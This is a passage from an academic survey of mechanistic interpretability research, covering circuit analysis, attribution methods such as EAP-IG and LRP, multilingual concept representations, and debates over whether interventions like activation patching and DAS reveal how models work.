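Symbolic theories also need operations that apply to many inputs. Someone who understands "capital of" can apply it to Poland or China. Older language models gave each word one fixed vector, and simple arithmetic on these vectors could capture some relations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "queen".

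Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found something similar in transformers. They gave the 24-layer GPT-2 medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they projected the state at the last position onto the vocabulary. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. The model seemed to retrieve the argument, then apply a function to it.

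The MLP layer made the change by adding a vector $o$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{19} = \tilde{x}_{19} + o_{19}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{19}$ is the state just before the MLP layer, when the top word is still "Poland". If $o_{19}$ represents "capital of" rather than "Warsaw", adding it to a state that represents China should give "Beijing". The researchers tested this with meaningless text, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which gives no hint of asking for a capital. They replaced the outputs of MLP layers 18 to 23 with the stored vector, and did the same for two other relations.

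| Relation | Right answer became the top word | Typical failure, no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% |
| Word to capitalised word | 53.5% | 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

The vector raised the right capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, so it usually helped but not enough to put the right answer first. But each vector came from a single prompt and worked on many other words in a context with no related text, which a memorised answer could not do.

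Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, the kind that word arithmetic handles best. In the larger GPT-J, capitalisation transferred well but the other two relations had weaker effects. The mechanism was also unnecessary when the answer was already in the prompt. When they removed 24 MLP layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 1% on a task that required capitalising a colour word. It fell by only 17% when the model could copy the word unchanged.

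Around the same time, Geva's team found that attention often extracts a fact from the subject's position. Merullo and colleagues say it is unclear when a model uses each mechanism or how the mechanisms interact. Northeastern's function vectors, which also carry a task into a new context, come from attention heads rather than MLP layers.

### One circuit for two tasks

If a model had a different circuit for every task, a complete list of its circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) therefore tests whether GPT-2 medium also uses the circuit for the Mary and John sentences on other tasks. The paper first confirms that this larger model has much the same circuit as GPT-2 small.

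For comparison, they used a task that describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. The colour circuit also begins with heads that detect a repeated word and ends with mover heads that copy the answer. But it relies on "content gatherers", which pass on information about the object in the question, instead of inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from a repeated name.

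The researchers took the most important 2% of heads for each task. Together the two circuits contained 32 heads, and 25 of these, or 78%, were in both. Four were only in the circuit for names and three only in the circuit for colours. The 78% figure depends on the 2% threshold, and the researchers admit that they have no exact way to measure overlap. But not every pair of tasks would overlap this much. A circuit for comparing numbers, which other researchers found in GPT-2 small, shares essentially no heads with the one for names.

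GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours instead of picking out the wrong ones. The researchers forced three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colours. They did the same to a "negative mover", a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no correct answer became wrong.

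The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, so this is not a practical repair. Adjusting the negative mover alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, which is unsurprising because that head directly lowers the scores of the wrong colours. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because adjusting only these raised accuracy to 81.5%, mostly by changing what later heads did. With both adjustments, the movers attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the answer, as expected from the circuit for names.

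Other researchers have since found partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads selected on symbolic prompts also affect answers to prompts in ordinary language. But both kinds of prompt ask for a yes or no, so the shared heads may only help produce the answer. The paper warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

### Narrow channels between layers

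An inhibition head and the mover it affects can be several layers apart, with many other heads writing to the same residual stream. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signal between them in the weights of GPT-2 small. They started from an existing score for how much of what one head writes another head reads:

$$\mathrm{CS}(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\|W_1W_2\|}{\|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|}$$

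The matrix $W_1$ describes what the earlier head writes, $W_2$ describes what the later head reads, and $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scores for whole heads were mostly noise, so the researchers used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components that each write along one direction.

If an earlier head writes equally strongly along 64 perpendicular directions and a later head reads only one of them, the whole head scores 1/8 because the other 63 directions are irrelevant. The component that writes along the direction being read scores 1. In GPT-2 small, one component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

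Scaling such a component in one direction kept the mover from attending to the first name, and scaling it in the other direction kept it from attending to the second, whatever the names were. The channel therefore carries a position in a list rather than the identity of a person. Some cognitive scientists had doubted that networks would learn such content-independent structure from data alone. Swapping the channel's contents between similar sentences removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' scores. However, the model gave the other name in only 35% of cases, so other parts of the model evidently still affected its answer.

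They then used the channel to explain why GPT-2 small gets worse at their laundry list task as the list grows. In this task, a prompt names several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and leaves the model to supply the missing one. The researchers could use the three strongest inhibition components to direct the mover to each item, because each position in the list had its own region of a three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and started to break up.

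Setting the components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The researchers again used the right answer to choose the setting. The result supports their view that the model has a usable index but can't always find the right place in it, and that the index itself has limited capacity.

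### Same or different

Bees, ducklings and crows can all learn to tell whether two things are the same. This judgement interests cognitive scientists because sameness is a relation that doesn't depend on what the things are. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied it in vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token.

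In the easier task, the model decides whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In the harder task, a visual version of the Stanford group's puzzle, it decides whether two pairs show the same relation. Children under six struggle with this task. CLIP and DINOv2, two models pretrained on large image collections, scored at least 97% on both tasks after fine-tuning.

In CLIP's early layers, the patches of an object mostly attend to other patches of the same object. Around layers 5 and 6, attention shifts to the other object in the pair, and in the harder task it then shifts to the other pair. Using the Stanford group's distributed alignment search, the researchers found that the early layers store shape and colour in separate subspaces, which let them change one without changing the other.

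They replaced the model's representations of both objects' colours or shapes with artificial ones, to see whether it could compare things it had never seen. It did well with sums of existing representations, did less well with blends of them, and failed with random vectors. The model's comparison therefore relies on more than a memory of particular objects, but it is less general than a rule that works on arbitrary symbols. In the harder task, the researchers could reverse the model's judgement of one pair by adding a single "different" direction at layer 5, regardless of how the objects looked.

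Some other models showed no clear division into stages. To test whether the stages help, Lepori and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on a limited set of shape and colour combinations, and rewarded some for developing one or both stages. The table shows accuracy on new images and on combinations absent from training. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Extra training goal | Easier task | Easier task, new combinations | Harder task | Harder task, new combinations |
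|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape from colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attend within objects, then between them | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either goal was enough for the easier task, but the harder one needed both.

### Do the categories belong to the model?

This training experiment is perhaps the best argument for starting from cognitive theory. If "perceive the objects, then compare them" were only a convenient description, training a network to work that way should not have helped it so much. Theories of mind also give researchers rival explanations to test. A network that checks two conditions and one that stores a template can give identical answers, so researchers need some idea of which parts to look for before they can tell the networks apart.

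The objection is that researchers may find human categories because they looked for nothing else. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) argues that layers and attention heads "do not map cleanly onto cognitive constructs" such as working memory, though it also argues that mechanistic tests are essential for finding out whether a model implements such constructs. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick concede that their masks can find only subroutines named in advance. If a network divided the task in a way that no psychologist has thought of, as it might, the masks would miss it.

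The Brown researchers answer mainly with controls that could produce evidence against a category. Number looked no more separate than in a random network, some vision models lacked the two stages, and the "same" judgement failed with random vectors. These results make it harder to argue that the methods find whatever the researchers want, but a different set of categories might still fit the same networks better.

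*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) offers a more modest defence. A symbolic theory can correctly describe the problem a network is solving even if the network only approximates the symbols. Knowing what the network approximates would still help explain its behaviour. But this defence weakens the link between theory and mechanism, because a theory that describes only the problem does not predict which parts researchers should find inside the network.

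Some recent work checks a model's categories against people's judgements. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) studies directions in a model's activations that separate kinds of events, such as possible and impossible ones. Positions along these directions predicted people's classifications of events better than the model's probabilities for the sentences did. The researchers also compared the directions with people's ratings of the same sentences, to learn which properties make an event seem possible.

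Researchers outside Brown have also studied word meaning by examining models' internals. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, traced the link between words and the surroundings they describe to attention heads in the middle layers. They found this link in transformers and state-space models, a newer design, but not in LSTMs.

A model's match with human judgements is weaker evidence about its mechanism than an intervention, because two systems can reach the same judgements for different reasons. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) makes this point about models of the brain and mind in general, and argues that such models can produce testable hypotheses about human thought only once researchers understand how the models work.

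## European groups outside Britain extend attribution and multilingual analysis

The European groups outside Britain study subjects ranging from grammar to image classifiers, and they share no source of hypotheses comparable to the theories of mind that Pavlick's group draws on. Their methods overlap more, especially attribution, which divides a model's output among the inputs and components that contributed to it. Some of the groups also come from translation research, which gives them a reason to ask whether a model handles different languages the same way.

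### Diagnostic classifiers in Amsterdam

The meaning of a sentence depends on how its phrases nest inside one another. The University of Amsterdam's work began with the linguistic question of whether a network that reads one word at a time could keep track of this nesting. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) avoided the complications of real language by using bracketed sums written out in words. They trained small recurrent networks to give the answers, then asked which of two procedures the best network was following.

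To evaluate (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), a recursive procedure works out each bracket separately, so after reading the 3 it holds −1 and has the 5 stored for later. A cumulative procedure keeps a running total for the whole expression, so at the same point it holds 5 − (2 − 3) = 6.

A diagnostic classifier is a probe trained to predict the value that a proposed procedure would hold at each step. Hupkes and colleagues used linear classifiers so that the probe would read out the value rather than calculate it. Across 5,000 nine-number expressions, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals of the cumulative procedure and only 0.52 with the results of the recursive one. The network was probably doing something close to the cumulative procedure. But the fit was poor when the brackets accumulated on the right, as in (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))), even though these expressions should be no harder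 for that procedure.

Like the Stanford group later, the Amsterdam researchers began with candidate algorithms, but at first they only read the network's states. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) also changed those states. The team studied an LSTM language model on sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", where the verb has to agree with "estimate". Using a method from cognitive neuroscience, they trained a separate classifier at each word and tested it at all the others. Classifiers trained between the subject and the verb worked at one another's positions, but those trained at the subject transferred poorly. The model apparently stores grammatical number in one form at the subject and in a longer-lasting form afterwards. When the model chose the wrong verb, the number information was often already faulty at the subject.

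They therefore paused the model just after the subject, adjusted its activations slightly to move the classifier's prediction towards the correct grammatical number, and let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on meaningless ones. Because the adjustment requires knowing the right answer in advance, it is useful as a test but not as a practical repair. Harvard researchers later edited Othello-GPT in much the same way. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that recent calls to check sparse autoencoders by intervening echo this early work on probes.

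### How GPT-2 compares two years

Later Amsterdam research draws less on linguistics. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studies a simple piece of arithmetic. Michael Hanna and Ollie Liu did the work in a research programme at Redwood Research, where Alexandre Variengien had helped find the Mary and John circuit.

Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 32. Across 10,000 such sentences, the total probability it gave to later years exceeded the total for the same or earlier years by an average of 81.7 percentage points. To find the components responsible, the researchers used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the start year always ended in "01". A component that receives 1701 instead of 1732 should push the model towards years that are too early.

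In this circuit, attention heads in layers 5 to 9 find the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, and MLP layers 8 to 11 then do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 raise the scores of years after the start year, layer 11 favours roughly the next 50 years, and layer 8 acts mainly through the other three. When only the circuit received the real start year and the rest of the model received "01", the probability difference was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. When the inputs were swapped, the difference was −36.6%, meaning the model gave wrong years more probability than correct ones.

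No single neuron in layer 10 can make the comparison, because a neuron's activation only scales one fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the possible years. The ten most important neurons together produce a rough version of it. The model also represents the start years in order along a curve, but this structure may not explain its ability to compare them. Performance hardly changed when the researchers removed the dimensions that contain the curve, and deleting all the year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output only reduced the difference to 64.7%.

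The circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on price ranges but 67.8% on rising sequences of years, where the model also used another MLP layer and two more heads. GPT-2 sometimes uses the circuit when it shouldn't, naming a later year when a prompt gives the year a war ended and asks when it started. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", with two digits for YY, the model repeats the same year and uses entirely different components. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general grasp of numbers.

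### Scoring every connection at once

Finding a circuit by patching is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, so testing each one separately takes 32,491 runs for every pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 and Haklay and colleagues extended to word positions, takes only three passes through the model. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, record every component's output. One backward pass then calculates, for all components at once, how sensitive the score is to each component's input.

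EAP's estimate can be wrong where the score is locally flat. Suppose a score equals an activation up to 1.5 and then stays level. The activation is 3 for the original prompt and 0 for the changed one, so patching lowers the score by 1.5. But EAP multiplies the change in activation by the slope at 3, which is zero, so its estimate is zero.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected this with integrated gradients, a method for scoring a model's inputs that averages the slope along a straight path between two inputs. In edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the score of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

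$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the word vectors of the original and changed prompts, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are what $u$ sends in each case, and $L$ is the score with its sign reversed. If the activation in the example moves in step with the prompts, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the others, an average of 0.4, so the estimated drop is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The true figure is 1.5. Five steps need at most 12 passes, still far fewer than 32,491.

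The team compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits that kept at least 85% of the model's performance with 1 to 2% of its connections. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. On subject-verb agreement, EAP missed the essential connection from the word vectors to the first MLP layer, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. But on the Mary and John task, both fast methods levelled off at about 60% with the usual score, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

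Hanna and colleagues also found that shared components are a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit kept 61% of performance on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit kept only 20% on the category task. This is a reason to be cautious about the overlap the Brown researchers found between their two tasks.

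EAP-IG has since become a standard baseline. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public comparison organised by a group that included Hosein Mohebbi of Tilburg and Gabriele Sarti of Groningen. One measure is the average gap between a model and its circuits at nine circuit sizes, where zero is perfect. On the Mary and John task in Qwen-2.5, a small model from Alibaba, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG scored 0.02. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1, EAP was slightly better, scoring 0.18 to EAP-IG's 0.22. Averaging several methods reduced the gap further in some cases. Researchers now use the circuits for other purposes too. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to choose which parts of a model to alter when editing its knowledge.

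### Tracing a prediction back in Barcelona

EAP-IG still needs a second prompt for comparison. At the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, Javier Ferrando had worked on an attribution method that other researchers used to detect invented content in machine translation. During an internship at Meta, he adapted it to trace any prediction from a single run of the model. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe the procedure:

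1. Start from the final vector at the last word, which determines the prediction.
2. Write this vector as the sum of what the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP layer added to it.
3. Score each contribution by how close it is to the sum, and discard those below a threshold such as 0.04.
4. Move to the earlier vectors that the remaining contributions came from, and repeat until nothing is left to trace.

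If the vector is $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, the closeness of one part is

$$p_j = \max\left(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\ 0\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part's importance is its share of the total closeness. Let the parts be (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), so that $y$ is (4, 2) and its length is 6. The distances from $y$ are 2, 3 and 7. This gives closeness scores of 4, 3 and 0, and importances of 57%, 43% and 0%.

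The third part changes the result but scores zero because it points the other way. Unlike activation patching, this method may therefore miss components that work against the answer. It also treats the attention shares as fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

In return, the method is fast, taking 5 seconds for 50 Mary and John sentences, compared with 8 minutes for a patching-based algorithm. The routes included most of the heads in the known circuit, plus several that were active on almost every sentence. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita compared the results with those for sentences containing three different names.

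Ferrando and Voita also used the method to criticise the greater-than experiment. The heads in that circuit were just as active when the start year was "01", which makes sense because the model still has to rule out "00". The heads became less important when the start year was "00". Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching depends too much on the researcher's choice of contrast. That criticism is fair, but the two results are compatible. A head can be equally active on both prompts while carrying a different year in each, and the original experiment tested the effect of that difference.

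The method needs no special prompts, so the researchers could use it to study how Llama 2 processed 1,000 ordinary web sentences. For words such as "of" and "the", the model used similar components within each part of speech, while the components it used for nouns and verbs overlapped much more. Which components it used also depended strongly on whether a token began a word or continued one. Some components were active mainly on code or on text in other languages.

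Researchers in Barcelona and Groningen also wrote a joint survey, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Ferrando, Nanda and others later studied whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question, and how that recognition relates to invented answers.

### Relevance propagation in Berlin

The Berlin group came from explainable AI, the older field that asks why a model made a particular decision. Its main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), dates from 2015 and originally measured how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. The basic rule is conservation. The output score is the total relevance, and each layer passes the same total back to the layer before it. For a unit $j$ that adds up inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$, input $i$ receives

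$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Take two inputs, $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = 3x_1 + 2x_2 = 8, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 2x_2 = 4$$

If the output is $h_1 + 0.5h_2 = 10$, $h_1$ gets a relevance of 8 and $h_2$ gets 2. The 8 is split into 6 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, in proportion to what each contributed, and the 2 is split equally between them. $x_1$ ends up with 7 and $x_2$ with 3, which again add up to 10.

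In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), relevance passes unchanged through a layer that applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. Transformers are harder because attention multiplies the attention share by the value vector, and both depend on the input. Researchers had used LRP on transformers before, for instance in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) to measure the importance of individual heads. But some early versions did not pass relevance through the MLP layers.

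In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute added rules for the missing operations. They split the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. According to the abstract, the method can score a transformer's internal representations as well as its inputs, using about as much computation as one backward pass.

Conservation guarantees that the scores add up to the output, but not that they are divided correctly. If the output is $2 \times 5 = 10$, an equal split gives each factor 5. But setting either factor to zero removes the whole 10, so a test that removes one input at a time would give each factor 10. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines such disagreements between attribution scores and removal tests in transformers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) extends the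 method beyond text, using a version of AttnLRP to score how strongly each past value affects a forecast.

Explainable AI influenced these methods more directly than linguistics did. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the original LRP paper among the saliency methods that Olah wanted to set apart from circuit analysis. Integrated gradients also began as a way to score inputs, and the European researchers extended both methods to the components inside a model. On its own, LRP still fits only the broad technical meaning of "mechanistic", because it doesn't intervene on anything.

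### Which language the middle layers use

Researchers at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, used several languages to separate what a model represents internally from the words it writes. In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Chris Wendler, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked whether Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text, uses English as an intermediate step when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English.

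The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word. In some, the model had to translate a word, in others repeat it or fill a gap in a sentence. A translation prompt might list French words with their Chinese equivalents and end with "fleur", where the correct next word is the Chinese for "flower". After each layer, they projected the state at the last position onto the vocabulary, as Geva's group had done, and compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English equivalent.

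They found three phases. In the early layers, neither word was likely. In the middle layers, the English word became likely, although the task contained no English. In the last layers, the word in the required language became more likely than the English one.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English than to other languages. They prefer this more careful interpretation to the conclusion that the model works in English and then translates. The projection can't settle which is right, because it only shows which words in the vocabulary best match a state. A concept shared by all languages could still look English if English words match it best.

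In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Clément Dumas, Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to test whether a model stores each concept separately for each language. Suppose one prompt asks for the Italian word for "book" and another for the Chinese word for "lemon". If the model stored concepts separately for each language, moving activations from the first prompt to the second could not produce the Italian word for "lemon". The researchers found that they could change the language without changing the concept, and the concept without changing the language. The output language became fixed in an earlier layer than the concept.

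They also replaced the representation of a concept with its average across several languages. The model translated slightly better with the average, which should have been useless if the languages used incompatible representations. This result is much stronger evidence for shared concepts than the appearance of English words in the middle layers, though the test used single, mostly concrete words. The result also fits the concept induction heads that Northeastern researchers describe in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

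Multilingual material was essential here. With English prompts alone, the researchers could not have told a concept apart from the word for it.

### Zurich, Munich, Denmark and Grenoble

At ETH Zurich, Alessandro Stolfo and Mrinmaya Sachan worked with Belinkov, using causal mediation analysis to study how language models do arithmetic. Researchers at ETH and EPFL also proved that the Stanford group's test needs limits on the alignment.

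Researchers in Munich, like Saphra at Harvard, study how mechanisms develop. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) tracks a language model's components and factual knowledge through training. Philipp Mondorf and colleagues, also in Munich, entered the 2025 shared task with the method that averages several circuit-finding scores. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, their best version reduced EAP-IG's gap from 0.08 to 0.04.

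Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark study how to judge steering methods and have published a reply to Stanford's AxBench. The Grenoble group has shown that several incompatible mechanistic explanations can fit the same network, and has measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary.

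## Does a successful intervention show how the model works?

Most of these groups use interventions, and Northeastern and Stanford rely on them most. Both treat a successful edit or swap as evidence for the explanation that predicted it. But several results since 2023 show that an intervention can succeed even when the explanation is wrong. Success proves that changing a part of the model can change the output, but not that the model normally uses that part the way the explanation describes.

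### Editing works in the wrong layers too

If causal tracing correctly locates a fact in a model, an edit should work better there than elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found that ROME, Northeastern's method for rewriting a fact, worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, but they compared only averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing*, Peter Hase and colleagues at Google and the University of North Carolina made the comparison for each fact separately.

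They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to write a false answer into each of nine layers, one at a time. Their score for an edit is the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

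where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or 0.90.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor make their edits, but the edits usually worked.

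ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, models, datasets and measures of success. They also designed a task that resembles tracing more closely, in which the edit must restore the true answer after noise has damaged the prompt. Tracing predicted success on this task, but much less well than the choice of layer did.

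They still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where a model carries information. The result is a bigger problem for using edits to confirm a location, because an edit might have worked just as well in another layer.

### How a patch can activate a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) proposed how an intervention could succeed in the wrong place. It studied patches that replace an activation along only one or a few directions, as Stanford's distributed alignment search (DAS) does.

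In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, with activations (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. No later part of the model uses the first neuron. The second would change the answer if it were active, but it is inactive for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. The model computes its answer through another path.

Copying the whole layer from A into B gives (1, 0), which changes nothing because the second neuron is still 0. Copying either neuron alone also changes nothing. But suppose the researcher patches along the diagonal $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations have components of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along it, so the result is

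$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)\tfrac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0, 1)$$

The second neuron is now active. If it pushes the model towards A's answer, the researcher will conclude that the diagonal represents the difference between the prompts, although the model never uses this layer to tell them apart.

DAS searches for directions that change the output, so it could well find this diagonal. The same problem could easily arise in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 hidden values into 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model.

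Makelov and colleagues tested this on the Mary and John sentences. In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but it contributes almost nothing. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for name order in this MLP and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights cancel, which should make little difference if the direction is genuine. The first column of results shows how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100% reverses the preference on average.

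| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the cancelled part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the cancelled part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

As in the two-neuron example, patching one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than patching the whole layer. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers removed a part of the direction that should not have mattered. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, and the researchers accept it as genuine.

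They also showed that patching a single direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change in the weights, the kind ROME makes. An edit could therefore create a new pathway through a layer that never stored the fact, which would explain why ROME works in so many layers.

### The reply from Stanford

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, obtained similar measurements but rejected the word "illusion". They argued that a genuine direction can fail the test of removing the part that the output weights cancel. Their example, taken from the original paper, is a toy network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. Both sides agree that the third neuron carries the number. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching that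 neuron changes the output from 1 to 5. With the cancelled part of the neuron's direction removed, the patch gives only 1.8.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this vector to length one. Rescaling brings the output back to 5, although they expect it to make the discrepancy larger. It does the same for the supposedly illusory direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, because with only one output the test gives the same result for both directions.

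Their more general point is stronger. Normal inputs vary an activation in many directions, including some that the next weights cancel, so part of a genuine representation may be cancelled too. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer would swap the genuine and illusory directions, but reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

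The two sides also disagree about whether DAS found anything in the MLP layer. The patch changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that is right 91.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure, and add that the preference measure can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved, but the answer is the same. The original paper argues that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so a patch to one component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

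Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction can pass that test by always producing the source's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. A researcher who followed this advice and insisted on high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would have rejected the MLP direction. But the reply does not show that high IIA rules out a dormant pathway. Despite the disagreement, Geiger became a co-author of the version of the original paper published in 2024.

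### Activations outside their normal range

No normal prompt produces the activation (0, 1) in the two-neuron example. Grant, Han and colleagues at Stanford, including Potts, studied this problem more generally in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Giving (0, 1) the first coordinate of (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. The researchers proved that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside almost any shape, except a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured shifts away from normal activations in three common methods, including a version of DAS and sparse autoencoders.

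Grant and colleagues call a shift in activations harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. A shift that is harmless for a claim about the output can still be harmful for a claim about the layers in between. When they added a penalty for unnatural activations to Stanford's earlier DAS experiment on Alpaca, the shift shrank without lowering accuracy, but the penalty reduces all shifts, not only the pernicious ones.

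To identify these, researchers need cases where they already know the mechanism. In the preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, leaving the models' behavior unchanged, but can become active when an intervention pushes later activations outside their normal range. Switching a pathway off then shows whether the intervention depended on it.

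With the three more visible kinds of pathway, DAS relied mainly on the planted pathway in 81 to 100% of its successes on a task with "he" and "she". On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. DAS will evidently use a hidden pathway if one is easy to exploit, and a high IIA will not reveal it. These results don't show how often such pathways arise in ordinary models, since the researchers planted these and chose their strength.

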